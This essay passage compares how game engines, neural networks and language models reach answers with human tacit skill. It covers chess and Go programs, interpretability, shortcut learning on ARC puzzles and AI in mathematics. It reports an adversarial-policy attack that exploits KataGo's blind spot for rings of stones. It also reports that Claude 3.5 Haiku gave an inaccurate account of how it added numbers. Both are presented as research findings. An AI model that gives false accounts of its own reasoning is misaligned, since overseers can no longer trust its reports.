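Board games are a simpler test than driving because their rules are complete and nobody disputes the result. Strong players also rely on judgments they can't fully explain, so it should be possible to check whether the programs that beat them learned the players' unspoken rules or followed different ones.

### Deep Blue

To choose a move, Deep Blue listed its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its answers to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line and worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move. Suppose a knight move allows two replies, worth +3 and −5 to the program, and a rook move allows replies worth +1 and 0. The program plays the rook move, because the opponent would answer the knight move with the reply worth −5.

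Deep Blue scored positions using about 8,000 features, such as whether pawns sheltered the king. IBM's team set most of their weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

Susskind treats Deep Blue as the standard example of a machine doing a task in a non-human way, and quotes Kasparov's complaint that it won by "brute number-crunching force". That is right about the search, since no person examines millions of positions a second. But Deep Blue evaluated those positions using a lot of human knowledge. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, point out that engines of that generation relied largely on what expert programmers had encoded. Deep Blue is therefore a mixed case, in which people stated what they could about good positions and the search made up for what they left out.

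Chess suits this method because even a crude evaluation is useful. If you count a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9 and add up each side's pieces, you have a fair idea of who is winning.

### Why the method failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround territory and can capture the other's stones by surrounding them completely. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a typical Go position about 250. A program that examines 200 million positions a second could search every line six moves deep in about nine seconds in chess and two weeks in Go. Real programs skip most of these lines, but the gap is far too large to close that way.

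Evaluation was a worse problem. All the stones are alike, so counting them is little help in judging a position. A stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may depend on a fight fifty moves later that starts on the other side of the board. Professionals talk about "thickness" and "good shape", but nobody could turn these words into a formula. This is an especially clear case of the obstacle Autor described.

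From 2006, programmers partly got round this problem by having the program finish the game many times with fast, half-random moves and count the wins. These programs reached strong amateur level, but around 2012 professionals could still give the best of them a head start of about four stones.

### AlphaGo step by step

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, used trained networks in place of the missing formula. The first part of its program AlphaGo was a network that proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, and it learned to predict the player's next move, much as a language model predicts the next word. It was right 57% of the time. If AlphaGo had consisted only of this network, it would have been a good example of the tacit-rules account.

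The builders then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and made the winner's moves more likely. The improved network won about 80% of its games against the one that only imitated people.

They also trained a network to judge positions, by predicting who would win. Its training data were another 30 million or so positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. (Positions from the same game are so alike that an earlier version had mostly memorised the results.)

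A search joined the proposals to the judgments. It follows a line of moves to a position it hasn't evaluated, estimates who will win from there, and adds the estimate to the average of every move along the line. Then it starts again from the top. At each step it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, where 1 is a win and 0 a loss. P is the probability that the proposing network gave the move. The search has tried this move n times, out of N tries across all the moves in this position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The search therefore favors a move if it has turned out well so far, or if the network gave it a high probability and the search has hardly tried it.

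In an invented example, a position has only two moves, A and B, and c is 1. The network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. Every line through A is worth 0.5 and every line through B is worth 0.6, but the search can't find B's value until it tries B. An untried move has a Q of 0.

| Tries of A | Tries of B | Value for A | Value for B | Next try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74 | 0.00 + 0.60 = 0.60 | A |
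| 13 | 0 | 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71 | 0.00 + 0.72 = 0.72 | B |
| 13 | 3 | 0.50 + 0.23 = 0.73 | 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80 | B |
| 138 | 262 | 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62 | 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.62 | B, narrowly |

The program plays the move it has tried most often, which after 400 tries is B. The network had given A four times the probability of B, but the search reversed that ranking.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

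### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game against Lee, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players had learned not to do this so early, because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. One commentator thought the move was a mistake. Lee took about 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose the game.

DeepMind said afterwards that the program had put the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000. A program that only imitated people would therefore almost never have made the move. AlphaGo could make it because its search and judging network let it depart from the human examples it had started with.

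Lee surprised AlphaGo in the fourth game with move 78, which the program had given about the same one-in-10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo answered badly, its estimate of its chances of winning stayed high until about move 87, and it lost. So the program's judgment was better than Lee's over the match but badly wrong in one unusual position.

### AlphaZero

AlphaGo's success left open whether a program needs human examples to get started. In 2017, DeepMind answered this with AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone.

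AlphaZero has one network, which gives both a probability for each move and an expected result. At first its outputs are random. The program plays itself, using a search like AlphaGo's, and training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search favoured and who won. Because the search usually improves on the network's first suggestion, learning to predict the search's choices makes the network better. The next search starts from better suggestions, and the cycle repeats. In the training run that McGrath and colleagues studied, training adjusted the network a million times, and the updated version took over the self-play every thousand steps.

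DeepMind reported that in a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional engines, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched about 60 million.

Conventional search has since come back, now combined with a neural network. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, which works this way, as the strongest engine. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 Elo ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. A 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. AlphaZero's victory therefore didn't show that examining fewer positions is better. Both programs use a trained network to judge positions, but they search differently.

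### How strong is the first impression?

In a 1987 article on managers, Herbert Simon described good judgment as "analyses frozen into habit". This almost literally describes AlphaZero's training, in which the network learns to give immediately the answers that the search took longer to find. If intuition is quick judgment without reportable steps, the network's output is a good candidate for it. Researchers can also test the network's judgment on its own by switching off the search, but they can't switch off a grandmaster's calculation in the same way.

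*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared AlphaZero and Leela with and without search in a tournament. One version without search played the move that the program's network rated most likely. Another used the network to judge the position after each legal move and played the move that led to the best position. The versions with search ran only 400 simulations per move.

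| Program | Most likely move | Best position one move ahead | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

By these ratings, AlphaZero with search would score about 94% against the version that judges one move ahead, a large gap for so little searching. This suggests that a master who plays instantly loses more strength than Simon thought, though the evidence comes from a network rather than a human master.

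Ruoss and colleagues also built a program that never searches. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate each legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and took about 8,864 days of computing. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict these evaluations. To play, the network rates each legal move and picks the one with the highest rating.

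The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The two groups of opponents are separate, so the ratings aren't strictly comparable. Memorization can't explain its play, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. It did not match Stockfish, even when Stockfish was limited to the same twentieth of a second per move.

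Newer networks do better. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level by taking its first suggestion. It won all five games this way against a player rated above 2100. So immediate judgment is enough to beat nearly everyone, but it depends on earlier search. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish's searches, and BT4 learned from self-play with search.

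### Human concepts in the network, and others

A machine's fast judgment could still be nothing like a human one, so McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which had learned without human games. As a position passes through the network, each of its 20 main layers produces a new set of numbers. The researchers tried to predict from each set whether, for example, the player had both bishops or could take the enemy queen. They used only a weighted sum of the numbers, which is too simple a method to do much chess itself.

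Many concepts turned up in the network. They were hard to predict early in training, became much easier after about 32,000 steps, and were mostly in place by the tenth layer. In the 12 positions where the method's prediction of Stockfish's score was far too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. The network's numbers seemed to include the capture already, so its "immediate" judgment may involve some looking ahead.

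But as AlphaZero got stronger, a few concepts became harder to find, including Stockfish's measures of threats and, in the later layers, of material. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in another grandmaster-level network. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move.

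I read this as evidence that some human chess concepts describe the game well enough for any strong learner to find them, and that a program can then go on to something else. It's weaker evidence about how the programs choose moves. A concept that a weighted sum can predict from the network's numbers may play no part in the choice, and one that seems to fade may only have taken a form that the sum can't detect.

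In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) investigated whether people could learn the "something else". They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, looking for weighted sums of the network's numbers that were higher all along the preferred lines. They called each of these sums a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

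They then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Three of them improved from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7, and from 3 to 5, each out of 12. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they scored 13 out of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 out of 51 after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two.

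In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move near the black king, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. AlphaZero later gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would have lost the game if the black pawn had not moved. Each idea in this plan is familiar to a strong player. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas belong in which kinds of position, and so don't consider some combinations that work.

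The researchers call their study a proof of concept, and that seems right. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, the new puzzles may have been easier, and the solutions may have taught the players only to look for stranger moves. A group that studied equally strange AlphaZero moves with no concept in common would have helped to separate these explanations. I find it most interesting that the grandmasters learned from examples without being given rules, which is how Polanyi thought people pass on tacit skills.

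### What Go professionals took from the programs

Professional Go players now routinely study with programs, and it shows in their openings. Teachers used to consider it premature to invade a corner early at the point three lines in from each edge, because the invader gets a small territory and the opponent gets a strong wall. After programs began playing the move, it became standard among professionals too.

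Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to grade 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Professionals also began to depart more often from earlier human play.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position. It uses KataGo, a free Go program, to estimate how small changes to the position affect who will own each point on the board. The measure stays nearly the same when KataGo searches ten times as much. But any study of this kind grades people by a program's judgment, so players who copied a program's habits would tend to score well whether or not they understood the moves.

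### How amateurs' play beats KataGo

A program's judgment can be badly wrong in positions that hardly ever arise. KataGo learned mainly by playing itself and is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and had access to the network's output for any position, but not to its weights. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

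The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo made 4,096 tries a move, enough to play well above the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo made ten million tries a move, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs.

It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. A group of stones dies when it has no empty points next to it, and people check for this by counting those points. KataGo's network misjudges rings. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture, often until one move before.

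More search helps less than you might expect, probably because the selection formula relies on the same network to propose moves and to evaluate positions. If the network gives the dangerous moves a low probability and rates the ring as safe, the search mostly tries other moves.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick from the attacker's game records. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine could copy the attack because it is a plan a person can understand and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. Other players have since used it against several more leading programs.

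KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that made only 32 tries per move. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 tries. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reported new ring attacks that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network and 56% against a May 2024 network making 65,536 tries, although KataGo's training had included positions from the earlier attacks. There seems to be no later published defence that withstands a newly trained attacker.

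KataGo plays far better than people on average but worse than they do in unusual positions. How much this weakness matters depends on whether its opponent seeks out those positions. If a dangerous ring of stones arose by chance in one game in 100,000 (an invented figure), the weakness would barely affect KataGo's results in ordinary play, but an opponent who knew about it could create such a ring in most games.

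Dreyfus expected that a machine without a human life would sometimes generalise in ways no person would. KataGo does so under these attacks, but counting the empty points around a ring doesn't require a body or human needs. A more likely cause is that self-play rarely produced such rings, so the network had little training in judging them correctly.

The comparison is a little unfair to KataGo, since nobody can play millions of games against a fixed copy of Lee Sedol to look for blind spots, which he may well have had. But a person who lost a ring of stones this way would probably watch for it in the next game, whereas KataGo's network stays the same until somebody retrains it.

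## What the workings and errors of AI systems show

Quite different methods can produce the same answer, so researchers need more than the answer to tell whether a machine reached it the way a person would.

Researchers can trace the calculation inside a neural network, compare its mistakes with people's, or give it unfamiliar problems and try to work out what rule it used. Only tracing examines the process itself. Mistakes and test scores are results, so anyone who draws conclusions about the process from them also has to supply an argument.

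### Adding on a clock face

Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do this kind of addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

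At first the network memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". A general method had been developing inside the network for some time before the seemingly sudden improvement.

A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too big. The network turned each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and represented the angle by its cosine and sine, which together fix a point on the circle. It then combined the two angles, A and B, using identities from school trigonometry:

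cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

On an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, nine o'clock is at 270 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. Five hours is 150 degrees, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

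The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. Two o'clock scores 1, one o'clock and three o'clock score 0.87, and eight o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

On a dial with 113 hours, neighbouring hours are only about three degrees apart, so an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network avoided this problem by using five dials at once. An hour moves the hand 14/113 of a turn on one dial, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

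Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the network's computation. Without the five dials, the network did no better than guessing. Without everything that varied at other speeds, it did slightly better than the intact network. This is evidence of how the network works, and it gives Susskind a clear example of a machine following different rules from people's. Described more loosely, though, the network adds as a child might add hours on a toy clock, by turning a hand by one amount and then by another.

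*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in another network, which receives the numbers as images and produces an image of the answer. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to do the same sums by different mechanisms, though the paper itself argues that one abstract method underlies them. So even two machines may reach the same answers differently, at least in their detailed mechanisms.

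### Adding 36 and 59

A commercial language model is far too big to take apart this way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of "features", each tending to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They used the stand-in to trace which features led to an answer, then tested these findings by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

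When researchers gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it completed the sentence with Austin. It could have memorised a link between the two cities, and a trace of its computation did show a shortcut of that sort, but the trace also showed an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. So for this question the model takes, at least in part, the two steps a person would take.

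The model adds in a less familiar way, following two paths at once. Given 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method schools teach. But the trace for this longer conversation showed the same two paths.

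The model also uses the last-digit path in text that doesn't look like a sum. To complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it has to predict the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active in this case too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

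The model's addition fits Polanyi's slogan about tacit knowledge, since the model can add but can't describe how it does so. It also resembles the Dreyfus brothers' account of experts, who, when pressed for rules, give the ones they remember from their first lessons. But the experts had once followed those rules, whereas Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying the 1, so it learned to produce them, and nothing tied them to its own calculation.

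For Polanyi, tacit knowledge also meant relying on some things while attending to others, and tracing features doesn't establish that a language model has anything like this distinction. The model's method also wasn't impossible to put into words, since the researchers described it, much as others had described what the newborn-care nurses knew.

In a medical example, the model's steps looked more like a person's. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and asked what other symptom to check for. The model suggested problems with her vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active, although the researchers hadn't mentioned it. When they suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. A doctor might well reason like this,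 but it was a textbook case. Lindsey and colleagues say that the model's medical reasoning often only partly follows logical steps, and that it seems to use many rules of thumb at once, some less sound than others.

The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does. The examples show that a model can work in these ways, but not how often it does.

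### Getting the same questions wrong

Tracing how a network reaches an answer requires access to its inner numbers, and nobody can trace a person's thoughts in the same detail, so mistakes are easier to compare. If a machine works as people do, you would expect it to make more mistakes on the questions people find hard.

A plain count of shared answers is misleading, because two good students agree on most questions anyway. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore used a measure they call error consistency, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

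κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means both are right or both are wrong. If one is right with probability p and the other with probability q, the agreement expected by chance is p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

Suppose two students each get 80 questions out of 100 right. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the questions. Their scores are the same however their mistakes fall, but κ isn't:

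| Both wrong | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Agreement, measured by κ, averaged 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was no higher between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, although κ between the two networks was 0.71.

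Those networks are now old, but newer systems still make different mistakes from people on some tasks. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) gave people and models six tests of reading charts. The models' patterns of errors resembled people's much less than people's resembled one another's. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, came closest to the human pattern.

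*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared people with AI agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. People and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both got about 82% right. Their κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.24, which means that both were right or both were wrong on about 78% of the questions, compared with the 70% or so expected by chance. Models of similar ability agreed with one another more, with a κ of about 0.4 to 0.6. When only the people were wrong, they had usually misunderstood something, whereas when only the model was wrong, it had failed to find the right passage about as often as it had misunderstood one.

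That study cites this as confirmation that people and agents "solve fundamentally different subsets of the benchmark". "Fundamentally" seems too strong, since they agreed on more than three-quarters of the questions. People don't always agree closely with one another either, as the 0.33 for pictures shows, though figures from such different tasks aren't strictly comparable. Some of the people's mistakes came from tiredness, and those show little about how people do the task when they are fresh.

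As Geirhos and colleagues say, consistent errors aren't sufficient for a shared strategy, since different methods can fail on the same hard cases. They also treat consistent errors as necessary, but it is doubtful that they always are. Two people who multiply by the same schoolbook method and make only careless slips will share hardly more mistakes than chance would predict. So a low κ counts against a shared method only when the mistakes are systematic.

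People and language models make some of the same systematic mistakes in everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found questions on which changing a single word, or putting the same problem in a different setting, affected people and models alike. The paper attributes this to shared mechanisms. That may be right, but language models learn from text written by people, so they might pick up common mistakes without sharing whatever causes them in people. Centaur, a model that researchers trained to predict people's choices in experiments, shows how closely a model can copy those choices.

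### The right answer for the wrong reason

A machine that has only copied people should have trouble with problems whose solutions are not in its training data. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC (now ARC-AGI-1), a set of puzzles meant to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

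ConceptARC is an easier set of puzzles in the same style, built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) concluded that a large gap remained between people and machines. By 2025, OpenAI's model o3 was getting 76% of ConceptARC's grids right, compared with 73% for people.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined whether the models had understood the concepts. One of the colleagues is Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has long questioned whether test scores show what people take them to show. The team asked each model to write down its rule along with its answer, then judged by hand whether the rule was the intended one, a different one that happened to fit the examples,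 or wrong.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the row. The models received the colours as digits. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave the correct answer in the test, but the rule it wrote picks out the least common digits, puts them in ascending order and takes the second. That rule correctly gives 5 for a row coded 2, 5, 8, but it would also give 5 for a row coded 5, 2, 8, where the middle colour is 2.

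Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means learning a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the examples but is unrelated to the task. Some of the models' other shortcuts were more elaborate. To find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones, Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This works as long as the shapes on top hide enough of the one below.

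About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify nearly a fifth of people's rules, and excluding those raises the human figure to about 9%. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models got digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts.

When the models got pictures instead, their scores fell sharply. With programming tools, o3 wrote the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but got only 29% of the grids right, partly because it often misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object. So a score can also understate a machine's ability to find the rule.

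Beger and colleagues found that the written rule matched the answer in more than 90% of the cases they examined, but a match does not show that the model used the rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 also matched its answer, though the model had not added that way. A model that writes the intended rule may be giving the explanation a person would give. That is less likely when it writes an odd rule about ascending digits for a puzzle about colours, since few people would explain the puzzle that way. Odd rules may therefore be better evidence than intended ones of how the model reached its answer.

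In another test, which doesn't rely on what models write about themselves, the group replaced the ten digits in the puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "#". This leaves every puzzle the same. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, scored lower on the new versions. Its score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. These are preliminary results for one model, but they suggest that some of its success depended on the digits.

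You can also test whether a solver has worked out the rule by having it apply the rule many times. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best openly available model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

This result is more encouraging than it looks. If the model's mistakes had fallen at random across all the grids, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. So it probably had a reliable rule for some puzzles. For many of the others, it seems to have had a rule that worked on only some grids, though it may also have made mistakes copying large grids.

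The number of examples also matters. A small network trained from scratch solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles when trained on three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when trained on 24. ConceptARC gives people only two to four examples.

### ARC-AGI-3

The newest test in the ARC series, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small interactive environments. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as success. People can solve all the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

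The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the environment. The foundation measured 62.7% with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and treats this as the figure for comparing models. It measured 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, which is the information the model keeps available from a long session.

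The lower figure is fairer for comparing models, while the higher one is more relevant to what a machine can do with the best available support. Brooks might add that some of the ingenuity behind the higher figure belongs to the people who designed that support. Even on the Standard harness, the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence against the view that machines can handle only problems like the ones they trained on.

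Both scores measure results, though, so neither can show whether GPT-6 Astra worked out an environment's rules as a person would or found some other pattern that was enough to win.

Mitchell's position in August 2026, two weeks before those scores, was about process. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they can't rely on their subjects' explanations either. Her cautionary example is a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. (The horse, Clever Hans, tapped out answers with his hoof and stopped when the questioner's posture changed.)

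GPT-6 Astra's scores don't refute this, because a very capable system could still work in a non-human way. But "alien" fits the five dials and the ascending digits better than it fits the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin, which a person might well take.

### Sorting the world in similar ways

People and machines may also group things in similar ways. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) had AI models pick the odd one out of three objects, such as a hammer, a saw and a banana. They collected 4.7 million choices covering 1,854 objects and found that 66 dimensions, such as whether something is an animal or food, were enough to predict the choices well. The dimensions made sense to people, and the objects clustered much as they do in people's choices.

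The dimensions come from choices, so this finding is also about results. Du and colleagues also found that the models' dimensions resembled patterns of activity in some regions of the human brain, which is closer to evidence about process but still only a correlation. Some likeness is to be expected, because hammers and saws have more in common with each other than with bananas, and people have written a great deal about all three. AlphaZero similarly came to represent some human chess concepts without training on human games.

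Mondorf and colleagues examined how models represented their puzzles internally while solving them. They compared each puzzle with one that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and one that used a different operation. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the representations of the two puzzles that shared an operation were more similar about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Controlling for how similar the grids looked barely changed this result. The effect was weaker, at about 65%, for puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts people had used to organise them.

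So the model groups puzzles by something more abstract than their appearance, which counts against the idea that it only matches surface patterns. But Mondorf and colleagues haven't shown that it uses these groupings to find its answers. To show that, researchers would have to change the model's representation of a puzzle and see whether its answer changed to match, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

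People and machines can also group objects similarly for different reasons. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used the odd-one-out game to compare people with image-recognition networks. Both used what objects look like and what they are, but the networks relied mainly on looks, while people relied more on meaning. Both might put a tomato with a strawberry rather than a hammer, the network mostly because they are red and round and the person mostly because they are food. Their answers would be more likely to differ if a red rubber ball replaced the strawberry.

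## Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Research mathematics looked even safer from machines than Go had. Autor gave proving a new theorem as an example of problem solving without a known procedure. In 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven hard problems, the mathematician Alain Connes said the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

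His view looks reasonable given how many possible proofs there are. A proof is a chain of steps, and with only 30 choices at each step, the number of possible 50-step chains has 74 digits. A chess program can estimate how well it is doing by counting pieces, but there is no similar score for a half-finished proof. Mathematicians still find proofs because they can often sense which approach is promising without being able to say why. Balázs (2026), in *The Power of Beauty and Elegance*, calls this an intuition for beauty and elegance.

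### Plans, claims and many attempts

*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) compares current AI systems to a research team. The systems use published mathematics to make a plan, then split it into smaller claims and look for a proof of each. They make many attempts at once, and some AI agents supervise others and drop approaches that aren't making progress. A human mathematician frames the question and guides the work.

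People already organised big projects in a similar way, using a "blueprint", which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of the statements in a proof and how they depend on one another. A blueprint lets a volunteer with a few free hours take on a single statement.

A model is much more likely to complete a proof if it can work on each part separately. Suppose a proof needs 20 claims, and a model has a 1% chance of proving any one of them in a single attempt. Its chance of proving all 20 in a single attempt at the whole proof is 1 in 10^40. But if it makes up to 500 attempts at each claim, or at most 10,000 in total, and keeps the ones that work, it has a 99.3% chance of proving any given claim and about an 88% chance of proving them all.

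The example overstates what the machine can do, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way. The calculation also assumes a reliable way to tell which attempts worked. If one of the 20 claims is false, no number of attempts will prove it, so a person or a machine still has to come up with a good plan, and intuition probably matters most there.

### Lean as a referee

Many of the recent results were checked with Lean, a programming language in which people or machines write a proof so that a computer can check every step. De Moura, who started Lean in 2013, compares writing a proof in it to playing a board game. The board shows what you know and what you still have to prove, and each move changes the goal until nothing is left to prove.

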